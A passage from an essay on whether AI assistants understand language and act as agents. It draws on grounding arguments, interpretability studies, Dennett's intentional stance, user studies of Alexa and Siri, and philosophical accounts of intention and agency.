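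*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) replaces the octopus thought experiment with a mathematical model. In the model, a learner receives only assertions that two expressions have the same value, as in a line of code that checks whether `x + 1` equals `3`. The learner succeeds if it can work out which expressions are equivalent without running the code. It can do this if each expression has the same value in every context. If an expression's value can depend on its context, as that of `x` does, the task can become impossible for any computer program. Ordinary language has many such expressions, including "I", "here" and "my next meeting". But the proof concerns all the languages in a broad class and a learner that receives only assertions, so it sets no specific limit on what a language model can learn from English.

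Many recent models learn from more than text. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) treats Bender and Koller's octopus argument as a variant of the Chinese room and argues that models that combine language with images connect to the world outside language. It concludes that the octopus argument is a good reason to train models on several kinds of data, but doesn't succeed against models trained this way. Bender and Koller may not disagree, because *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* reads them as allowing that images, and especially cooperation with the people on the islands, might change the outcome.

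### Who connects "timer" to a timer?

An assistant also differs from the octopus in that some of its words make things happen. When someone says "Set a timer for ten minutes", the interpretation layer produces the name of a function, the function starts a clock, and ten minutes later the phone rings. The execution layer provides a causal link between the word "timer" and an actual timer, which the language model is supposed to lack.

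If understanding requires grounding, the code that developers wrote may be what comes closest to providing it. A 2016 assistant that could set a timer had a stronger connection to timers than a language model that can only chat about them. Yet people who say that an assistant is "only" a language interface to developers' code usually count that code as evidence against understanding.

The connection between word and action might still belong to the developers, who decided that "timer" should start a clock and could have made it switch on a lamp. If they did so by mistake, a conventional assistant would switch on the lamp, say "Your timer is set", and do the same thing the next day, unless someone had written a check for this error. Its intent classifier does not depend on what timers are, so the developers, or users who complained to them, would have to notice the problem.

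A model-driven assistant might detect it too. If the function returned "lamp on", the model could alert the user, switch the lamp off again, or look for another way to set a timer. Whether the word was linked to the right thing would then affect what the system did next, which is a reason to say that the grounding belongs partly to the assistant.

This grounding is still limited, because the model receives only what the functions report. If the faulty function returned "timer started", the model could not find out about the lamp. A misleading tool result caused the same kind of mistake with the overdue instalments in VAmoS Energy. If a phone could detect whether the alarm went off, the developers' report would no longer be the only thing connecting its words to the world.

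The question isn't settled just because someone else set up the connection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet still refer to elms when they say "elm", because other people can identify the trees. Human speakers borrow much of their grounding this way, but they can usually add to it by going to look at a tree. A conventional assistant has no comparable way to find out about timers. Searle would reject all of this because, in his view, a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who program and use it.

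### Katz's complaint

Boris Katz of MIT, who helped build the technology behind assistants, had similar doubts. He developed START, a 1980s system that answered questions in ordinary English and whose ideas later helped IBM's Watson win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In an interview for *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), Katz said he was proud of Siri and Alexa but also almost embarrassed, because "these programs are so incredibly stupid".

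Katz thought that machine learning was good at finding regularities, and that people repeat themselves enough for this to look like intelligence. Babies don't learn to speak from text alone. They touch and see things before they learn the words for them, and Katz believed that this combination of experience and words makes understanding possible.

A test from the following year supports Katz's low opinion of that era's assistants. For *Does Your Intelligent Assistant Really Understand You?*, in *Speech Technology*, Deborah Dahl and Christy Doran gave five assistants 189 questions and commands. On average, they judged 46% of the responses good, compared with 38% in a similar test in 2016. Even on basic questions, such as the time or the nearest pizza place, only 63% were good. When asked for the nearest star besides the sun, one assistant found no exact match for "The Star" and offered a list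 of pubs. Siri answered "What does Siri mean" with a joke, but offered a web search for "Does Siri have any particular meaning?" This is poor understanding by the standard of procedural semantics too, because the two questions should lead to the same procedure.

Katz's explanation has held up less well. One of his examples was the sentence "This book would not fit in the red box because it is too small." A listener has to know that "it" means the box, and that it would mean the book if the sentence ended in "too big". Katz said that this often took a deep understanding of the world, which machines lacked. Vid Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that by 2019, language models with extra training on such puzzles, which are named after SHRDLU's author, solved more than 90% of a standard set. The models had learned only from text, so either the puzzles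 need less understanding than Katz thought or text can teach more of it.

### Looking inside the models

Behaviour alone can't easily distinguish these two possibilities, so some researchers examine what happens inside the models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it transforms in many steps. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to ideas, such as "Texas". They then change a pattern and see whether the output changes accordingly, because a pattern could be present without the model using it.

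In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a copy of the model with more interpretable parts, used it to trace how the model produced particular outputs, and tested the results by altering the original. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas, then answered "Austin". When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". So the model seems to have worked out the state before answering, although "Texas" appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

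The same study found short-range planning. The model had to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the next line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". A model that chose each word without preparing for later ones wouldn't behave this way.

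In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (also 2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues tested whether models keep track of situations. In their stories, two characters each filled a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other did, and the model was asked what one character believed was in a container. By moving internal activity from one story to another, the researchers found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had linked each character to a container and its contents, and used these links to answer. An assistant needs something like this to work out whether Priya already knows about a delay.

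Other results from the same year are less favourable. Jatin Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the poem task to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, and found that it improvised instead of choosing its rhyme in advance. On programming tasks, it planned only some of the time. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets. The model predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on them, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation and implied different laws for different samples of solar systems. A model can evidently make good predictions without learning the principle that explains them.

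The positive findings also come from a small part of what these models do. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their example of planning covers one line of verse, which is much shorter than a series of tool calls. Researchers name a pattern "Texas" because of the text that activates it and the effects of changing it. This establishes the pattern's role inside the model, but one could still ask, as Fodor did about the chess program, what makes that role about Texas.

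Even so, these methods could answer the narrower question of whether an assistant's model has internal patterns that work like the slots in a conventional assistant. In the request to tell "whoever I'm meeting next" about a delay, researchers could wait until the model had read the calendar, replace its internal pattern for Priya with one for another guest, and see whose number it looked up. If it looked up the other guest's number, the pattern would be working like a slot, even though no developer had defined it.

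## Is an assistant an agent if treating it as one works?

Researchers can look for patterns inside a model to find out whether an assistant has anything like a belief about Priya. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought behaviour was the better evidence. On his account, a system has beliefs and goals, and is an agent in that sense, if people can reliably predict what it does by assuming it has them.

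### Three ways to predict a machine

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if the clock breaks or someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

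The third strategy is the intentional stance, which has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers those goals if those beliefs are true.

The usual rule for the second step is to assume it believes the relevant truths it has had a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, for example that someone trustworthy told it something untrue.

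Dennett claims that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable by someone who attributes beliefs and desires to you. One objection is that this makes everything a believer. A lectern stays where it is, so one could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

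One can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank, so little about it concerns heat in particular. Dennett imagines improving it step by step, adding an eye to detect people shivering, an ear to hear complaints, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to imagine the device doing any other job and gives us more reason to say that its internal states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which the improved thermostat starts to have real beliefs.

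### A timer and a late message

A conventional assistant is closer to the simple thermostat. For *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment*, Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal (2023) recorded people in eight households using their smart speakers. In one recording, a man the researchers call Lukas asks Alexa for a 20-minute timer. About 40 seconds later, he says "Alexa, timer minus five minutes". Alexa starts a second timer, for five minutes, and offers to give it a name.

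The intentional stance leads to the wrong prediction here, because a helper who knew about the first timer and wanted to do what Lukas asked would have shortened it to 15 minutes. The design stance works better. If the assistant has an intent for setting timers, with a slot for the duration, then "timer" and "five minutes" fit it well, while "minus" may not match anything in it. We can't confirm from the recording that Alexa worked this way, but someone who reasoned like this would have predicted the second timer.

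Lukas then told Alexa to delete "timer one and two", which also failed, and he needed three more turns to get the timer he wanted. His first attempt had no verb, and Habscheid and colleagues suggest this may have been "computer talk", the odd phrasing people adopt because they think it suits a machine. If so, Lukas was already trying to take the design stance but misunderstood how Alexa was designed.

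The intentional stance is of some help here. Someone who has never heard of intents can use it to predict that a question about the weather will get a weather report. But someone who knows the list of intents can predict this too, along with many of the assistant's mistakes.

The design stance lets us predict less about a model-driven assistant. For the message to "whoever I'm meeting next", we can use it to predict that the harness will reject a malformed call and ask before sending anything. But it doesn't help us predict whether the model will look past the "Focus time" entry, because no developer wrote a rule about that. We can easily predict this from the intentional stance. The assistant is trying to find a meeting with another person and has read that "Focus time" has no guests, so it will check the next entry.

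The intentional stance can greatly reduce the number of actions we have to consider when predicting what an assistant will do. VAmoS Energy's tools can be called in a huge number of sequences, but only a few make sense when a caller wants to pay a bill. Dennett makes the same point about chess, where a player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them. The stance rules out most of the moves, even if it doesn't identify the one the player will make.

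Treating an assistant as an agent can even predict some of its failures. The assistants that repeated the account tool's misleading balance in VAmoS Energy fit Dennett's rule for false beliefs, since they got the claim from a source they had reason to trust. But some of the same assistants also answered a television news programme, and knowing how the software separates a caller's speech from other sound would have helped predict that more than any guess about their goals. Predicting a model-driven assistant well requires both stances.

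### How people treat assistants

Dennett's test is whether the intentional stance works, not whether people adopt it. People have often adopted it toward very simple programs.

The classic case is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and did not intend to invent the chatbot. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes how the program looked for keywords and applied rules for taking sentences apart and reassembling them. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life to Publicizing the Threat of A.I.* quotes his example of a rule that turns "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" means. Someone who knew the rule could predict that ELIZA would answer "I am a teapot" with "How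 long have you been a teapot?"

Weizenbaum later recalled that when his secretary first tried ELIZA, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. The tendency to project human qualities onto a machine is now called the ELIZA effect. The anecdote is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because people may want privacy for what they type even if they think only a machine will process it.

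In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues ran experiments on people's social responses to computers. For *Are people polite to computers?*, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then answered questions about its performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher, much as people are kinder about someone's work when that person is asking. A second study with 30 people and talking computers had the same result.

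These were small samples, but Nass and colleagues built a research programme, "Computers Are Social Actors", on the idea that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon argued that this behaviour is an overlearned habit. They rejected the explanations that people think of the computer as human or that they respond socially on purpose. If Nass and Moon were right, the participants' politeness is weak evidence of what they believed.

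People don't treat computers exactly like people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants deferred more to an interviewer and tried harder to engage or appease it when told it was human than when told it was a computer.

Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen interviewed 14 users of assistants for their 2016 paper "Like Having a Really Bad PA" and found that people's expectations differed greatly from what the assistants could do. By Dennett's standard, this counts against calling the assistants of the time agents, because people who expected a capable helper made bad predictions.

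*Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* reports what children think. In 2022, 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools filled in a questionnaire, and 28 children took part in group interviews. Asked what kind of thing Alexa was, 82% chose "artificial intelligence", 15% "an object" and only 1% "human". They were much less sure about its abilities:

| Question about the smart speaker | Yes | Maybe | No |
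|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Can it make decisions? | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |

Far more children said the assistant could make decisions than said it chose to do things. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so answers to such surveys evidently depend a lot on the wording. In the interviews, most children thought the devices followed people's instructions or were under their direct control. But some explained Alexa's behaviour by its moods, and thought it went silent after someone shouted at it because it was sulking. The shouting may just have made the words harder to recognise.

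Adults are also unsure about language models. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming reported in 2024 that two-thirds of 300 Americans saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and that people who used it more rated this possibility higher. A person could easily attribute consciousness to ChatGPT without attributing agency to it, or the reverse, but the result makes it harder to dismiss attributions of mental states as beginners' mistakes.

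### A mistake, a game or a joint effort

One explanation is that companies encourage people to misunderstand what they are talking to. Apple advised users in 2011 to talk to Siri "as you would to a person". In *To believe in Siri*, Natale (2020) calls the result "banal deception". In his view, users are deceived because a single name and voice hide the company that runs Siri and the separate systems that recognise speech, process language and retrieve information. He doesn't think users mistake Siri for a human being. Users feel in control because they give the orders, but the company controls the systems that carry them out.

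The 2018 blog post *Folk psychology and Alexa* goes further and argues that designers lead people to explain what assistants do in terms of beliefs and desires, even though the underlying mechanisms make such explanations wrong. It cites a 2001 paper by engineers who openly said they wanted their software to give an impression of social intelligence and saw no need to reproduce the real thing.

Natale's point about control is sound, and it matters when someone says "Alexa decided" something that Amazon decided. But an assistant's many parts don't rule out agency, any more than a person's neurons do. The blog post itself ends with this problem: if machines without minds can be completely convincing, why are we so sure that other people have minds?

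Another explanation is that people know the device has no inner life but play along, treating it as a character, as they would a puppet or someone in a film. This would explain how a child can say that Alexa is artificial intelligence and also suggest, as one girl did, a gravestone in the garden if it broke. Playing along also allows for strong feelings, since people cry at films without believing that anyone has died. In 2023, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, described grief and heartbreak after its maker removed erotic features.

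Make-believe doesn't fit all the evidence. Players usually know that they are playing, whereas participants in experiments like Nass's tended to deny that they had responded socially. The make-believe could be implicit, acted out without thinking, but then it is hard to tell from habit. Many of the children also seemed honestly unsure. And pretending doesn't normally help anyone predict things. A child can pretend that a teddy bear wants tea, but that doesn't help the child predict what the bear will do. If someone assumes that an assistant wants to reach Priya, and correctly predicts that it will try her email address after the text fails, the prediction works whether or not that person is pretending.

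Habscheid and colleagues see agency as something that people and devices achieve together from moment to moment, not something a device simply has or lacks, so it can grow or shrink within a single conversation. They analysed about 106 minutes of video and 18 hours of audio turn by turn. While setting up the speaker, Lukas was impressed that it could tell by voice that his flatmate was adding bananas to the shopping list. A little later, after it failed to answer questions about Covid-19 figures, he said that Alexa was "unable to cope".

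In another household, a man called Jan-Ole asked Alexa to tell his girlfriend's father a joke. When noise from the kitchen drowned it out, he complained that "Alexa is telling a joke", as though someone had interrupted a guest. Earlier, he had tried to get the speaker to call his girlfriend Damaris, but it couldn't find her among his contacts, though he could see her name in the app on his phone. Habscheid and colleagues say that this failure reduced the agency of both, because neither Jan-Ole nor the device could do what he had planned. So on their view, one side doesn't necessarily gain agency when the other loses it.

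This account describes well how people's treatment of a device changes, and it explains why the same person can call Alexa clever and hopeless within minutes. But agency in this sense requires no beliefs or goals, so the account doesn't compete directly with Dennett's. It also explains less about an assistant that works through a list of tasks overnight, when nobody is there to treat it as anything.

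### Between a tool and a partner

In *The AI-Stance* (2023), Strasser and Wilby think that Dennett's design stance and intentional stance both misdescribe some machines. The design stance makes them look too simple, and the intentional stance suggests they have a full human-like mind, perhaps with moral responsibility. Strasser and Wilby propose a category between tools and partners for systems that work with people on a shared task.

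Strasser and Wilby first argue against two stricter views of agency. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a single belief or intention in isolation. For example, someone can't intend to pour a cup of coffee without believing that coffee is a liquid and knowing what pouring is. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to join in shared activities long before they have such a full set of beliefs. If Davidson were right, children would have to jump suddenly from no intentions to a whole system of them. Searle held that only living things can have real intentions, but Strasser and Wilby argue that biology may be just one way to produce agency.

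Strasser and Wilby's "AI-stance" treats a system as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. In the late-message example, someone taking this stance would expect the assistant to be resourceful in reaching Priya, but not to consider whether the user should leave the house on time. The stance applies only within the domain the system was designed for. It allows people to give the machine a limited share of moral responsibility for what they do together, although Strasser and Wilby accept that blaming or forgiving a machine seems senseless.

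The split between means and ends describes many assistants well, but parts of the proposal are outdated. It rested on the assumptions that artificial general intelligence was far off and that a system's domain would have clear limits. The same language model can now move a meeting, dispute an electricity bill and write a poem. Current models also sometimes refuse a request or suggest a different goal, so they aren't "completely silent" about ends, regardless of where their standards for judging ends came from.

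### Is the pattern in the assistant or in the observer?

All these stances are strategies for an observer, so one objection is that the intentional stance's success in predicting an assistant may show only that the observer doesn't know enough about how the assistant works. A useful description can still be inaccurate. The map of the London Underground, for example, shows curved tunnels as straight lines.

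Dennett considers a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that Martians could predict everything people do by calculating the movement of every particle. They wouldn't need to think about people's beliefs and desires, which might suggest that people have beliefs only from a less intelligent point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, someone who calculated every number inside a language model might miss that a text, an email and a message through another app are all ways of telling Priya about the delay.

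Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this idea more exact with a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot always works and takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes, describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

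Information theory shows how the saving depends on the number of exceptions. If a fraction q of the dots break the pattern at random, then listing the exceptions efficiently takes about

$$900 \times \left[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right]$$

bits, plus a few more to describe the stripes. With 1% exceptions, this is about 73 bits. With 25%, it is about 730, which is still a saving. With 50%, it is 900, and the pattern has gone. So a pattern can be real even if it is often wrong, and whether it saves anything depends on the dots, not on who is looking at them.

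Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of such cells. Someone could predict its next move by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method is more likely to be wrong but far quicker, and it works because the configuration really does play chess.

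This answers the simple form of the objection. If the intentional stance makes good predictions about an assistant, the explanation must lie partly in the assistant. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, saying that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, "only by selling the patterns to others". By the same test, the number of people who talk to Alexa as if it were a person is no evidence that it is an agent. They would have to predict its behavior better by treating it that way. Researchers have since tried to formalize this comparison.

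The test supports the contrast between assistants that List's account suggested. Describing behavior in terms of goals shortens a log of a model-driven assistant's calls much more than a log of what a conventional assistant did. The difference is one of degree, as it was with the thermostat. A user who doesn't know the list of intents may still do best by treating a conventional assistant as a limited helper.

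Two people can find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with exceptions, and both can do well by betting on them. Dennett accepts, as a drawback of his reply, that there may then be no further fact about which pattern is right. When Alexa started a second timer, Lukas saw a mistake by something that was supposed to help him. An engineer might see an intent classifier working normally on an unusual sentence. On Dennett's view, both can be describing real patterns, even though they disagree about whether anything went wrong.

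Critics have found this too weak to count as realism about beliefs. Millhouse (2021) says it remains unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern only if a short computer program could translate its physical states into that pattern. This would exclude interpretations that the interpreter mostly supplies, as with the lectern, where all the content of its supposed beliefs comes from the person describing it. But passing the test would only show that an assistant's states are organised like beliefs and goals. Some philosophers think an agent must also be conscious, or have something at stake in what it does, and the test would not show either.

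## What do stricter accounts of agency require?

For Dennett, a system is an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts what it does. Stricter accounts also look at how the behaviour comes about. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares someone who falls off a cliff with someone who dives into the sea. Both move through the air in much the same way, but only the diver is doing something. Philosophers disagree about what the diver has that the falling person lacks, and their answers affect which of a thermostat, a conventional assistant, a model-driven assistant and a person count as agents.

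### A belief and a desire

The most widely accepted answer goes back to a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry explains, Davidson's account has two parts:

1. The agent wants some end and believes that acting in this way will achieve it. Together, the desire and the belief are the agent's reason.
2. This desire and belief cause the action.

Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire, paired with the matching belief about Gus, would make sense of the trip, but only the pair that made him go explains it.

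On Davidson's account, an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who intentionally turns on a light may also alert a burglar without knowing one is there. Similarly, an assistant that texts the wrong Anna could be an agent that made a mistake, so errors don't show that it isn't an agent. Davidson was thinking of bodily movements, so applying his account to software requires substituting tool calls for them.

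The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency stresses that an agent must be able to use the contents of its beliefs and desires as premises in reasoning about what to do. Even if a thermostat's reading and setting count as a belief and a desire, it can't combine them with anything else. A conventional assistant is similarly limited in how it can use its record for "Text Anna." If the text fails, it won't try email unless a developer wrote that step.

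A model-driven assistant does better. If it learns that the 14:00 entry has no guests, it looks further, and if the text to Priya fails, it may write an email. Its information changes what it does while its goal stays the same. But most defenders of Davidson's theory also require that internal states with the right content cause this pattern of behaviour.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models probably have internal states that represent the world. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A separate program could read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing this activity could change the model's moves. The model played equally well after an opening move that researchers had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised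 games.

But a representation isn't yet a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of wanting and believing. Someone wants a result if they are inclined to do things that would probably produce it, supposing their beliefs were true. Someone believes a claim if they are inclined to do things that would probably get them what they want, supposing that claim and their other beliefs were true. By these definitions, an assistant wants Priya to know about the delay when it tends to act in ways that would inform her if its information were correct.

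Goldstein and Levinstein consider two reasons to doubt that language models have such dispositions. One is that the models only produce text, which hardly matters when that text can be a tool call. The more serious doubt is that small changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so it may have no stable goals. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the variation. The first suggestion fits the late message fairly well, because the goal has to last for only four tool calls. The second is harder to test, since almost any answer might please someone.

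Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, and their evidence comes from models no newer than GPT-4. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further, concluding that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it surveys. Researchers could help settle the question for a particular assistant by replacing its internal pattern for Priya with the one for another guest, and by checking whether it keeps the same goal when the user rewords the request.

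Davidson's theory also has a well-known problem, which he helped to identify. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. A belief and a desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. One common reply is that the desire must also guide the movement as it happens. The climber's desire didn't do this, since he wouldn't have adjusted his grip if the rope had been stickier. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution, but the guidance requirement supports the view that a model-driven assistant acts, because it can adjust each call to the result of the last one.

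### Knowing what one is doing

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tied intentional action to the agent's own knowledge. Her test is to ask "Why?", meaning for what reason. Suppose a man is asked why he is moving his arms up and down. He says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water, and asked why again, he says he is poisoning the people in the house with poisoned water. If he answered instead that he wasn't aware he was pumping water, he wouldn't be doing so intentionally.

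The agent must have this knowledge without observation. I need to look at the board to know what someone else is writing on it, but not to know what I am writing. The knowledge also sets the standard for the action. Anscombe says that when someone means to do one thing and does another, "the mistake is in the performance", not in the judgement.

A thermostat cannot answer the question "Why?" A developer could program a conventional assistant to answer with a template such as "Because you asked me to set a timer", but the assistant would give the same answer even if a faulty handler had switched on a lamp instead.

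A model-driven assistant can give a series of answers when asked why it is acting. It is reading the calendar to find the next meeting, and it is looking for the meeting so that it can tell the other person about the delay. However, it may get these answers by reading the log of its own calls, as an engineer would. Anscombe would count that as observation, and on her account agents know what they are intentionally doing without observation. One could test this by adding to the log a call that the model never made, then asking the model about it. If the model explained the false entry as readily as the real ones, this would suggest that its explanations come from the log. If it rejected the entry, and changing its stated aim before a call also changed the call, it would be closer to meeting Anscombe's condition.

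The "Why?" test has a flaw even for people. Asking "Why are you pumping water?" tells the man that he is pumping water, so he may have learned it from the question. The problem is worse for a language model, because the question becomes part of the text it answers from.

Anscombe's defenders argue, without relying on questioning anyone, that an agent's knowledge of what she is doing is part of the action rather than a report on it. Someone can be writing a letter even while taking a break to cook a snack. On their account, this is true during the break because the writer represents herself as writing a letter, and this representation guides what she does. An assistant waiting for the user to approve a text is in a similar position, except that the harness keeps the task active during the wait.

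### Plans that last

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that Davidson's theory leaves out how people organise actions over time. Suppose someone finds holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive. Once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, she can stop deliberating and book a hotel there, although she still doesn't think it is the better choice. On Bratman's account, an intention has to do several things:

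- It settles a question, so that the agent can stop deliberating.
- It leads to further plans about the means, such as the hotel.
- It resists reconsideration, because a plan that changes every hour can't coordinate anything.
- It fits coherently with the agent's other plans.

These conditions matter for requests with several steps. Suppose the next meeting has eleven guests and a model decides to write only to the organiser. If this decision works as an intention, the model will look up only the organiser's details and address the message to one person. It will reconsider only if it learns something relevant, such as that the organiser is ill. A model that decides again at every step might write to the organiser and then to all eleven guests.

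A conventional assistant keeps a half-completed request and asks for the missing information. But it doesn't plan how to fulfill the request, because a developer decided the next steps in advance. In this respect it is like a thermostat with a weekly schedule, which also stores a plan that somebody else made.

In a model-driven assistant, the plan is often in the accumulated text. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. Leonard does make plans, so it seems that a planner can keep plans outside their head. But to be intentions in Bratman's sense, the model's recorded decisions must constrain its later choices. They don't if the model regularly ignores them or behaves no differently when someone deletes them.

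Sergio Tenenbaum argues that Bratman's special kind of state is unnecessary. On his view, the same rational requirements apply to the stages of an action in progress and to the steps of a plan. For example, buying the milk is already part of making the omelette. If he is right, nobody has to find a stored intention in an assistant whose calls are stages of a single action.

Someone with two equally good options has sufficient reason to take either, so it isn't obvious what is wrong with switching between them. In his later work, Bratman suggests that switching conflicts with people's normal desire to govern their own lives, which requires a consistent standpoint over time. A model-driven assistant may keep to a plan for one task, but it is much less clear that it has its own standpoint that lasts across tasks.

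### Having something at stake

Davidson's theory seems to exclude the single-celled organisms that some theorists count as agents, such as bacteria that swim towards sugar. Its defenders can reply that it describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. A leading account of the simpler kind still excludes AI assistants.

Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed definitions of agency and found a common core, that of a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this:

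- **Individuality:** the system itself creates and maintains the distinction between itself and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of changes in how it interacts with its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** it makes these changes according to norms that come from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

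A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person but follows no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother provides the warmth. The bacterium meets all three conditions.

They describe the asymmetry with three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E have the same form. The last equation introduces the asymmetry, because during some period T, the system changes p, which is part of Q. For example, a diver changes these conditions by using their muscles to jump from solid ground into free fall, after which gravity mostly determines how they move.

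In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that depend on and enable one another, each of which would tend to run down if isolated from the network. The agent must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. A thermostat doesn't change the temperature of a room to keep itself in existence, and a conventional assistant doesn't send a text for that reason either.

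Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models. They find no individuality, because people maintain the system and it isn't clear whether "the system" is the text being processed, the network or the hardware. They also find no normativity, because the model's goals come from outside it. A model partly meets the asymmetry condition because, although it reacts to prompts, it can use tools and memory to shape its own later inputs.

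Barandiaran and Almendros also say that models don't notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. This is weaker evidence against a model-driven assistant, which can read an error message and try another approach. They could still answer that the failed text violates the user's standard, not the assistant's own.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the self-maintenance agency depends on includes more than survival. In their view, habits and identities also sustain themselves through action, so someone who writes philosophy is maintaining an identity as a philosopher, even if the writing doesn't help them survive. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary.

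So software could qualify in principle. Suppose an assistant had to earn the money for its own computing and changed its behaviour when funds ran low. Its continued operation would depend on what it did. To qualify, it would still need parts that kept one another going, instead of relying on a data centre's staff. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of such agency may be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms could revolt instead of following orders.

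### A profile instead of a verdict

Giving the same "no" to a thermostat and a model-driven assistant hides large differences between them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) recommends thinking about agency in several dimensions instead of looking for one correct definition. The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes five in *Understanding Artificial Agency*:

| Dimension | Lower level | Higher level |
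|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks and maintains certain states despite disturbances | Compares possible actions by the value of their likely outcomes |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without someone setting it off | Relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Acts on a physical or virtual world under human supervision | Acts on the physical world without help or monitoring |
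| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful as means | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | No separate lower level | Has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

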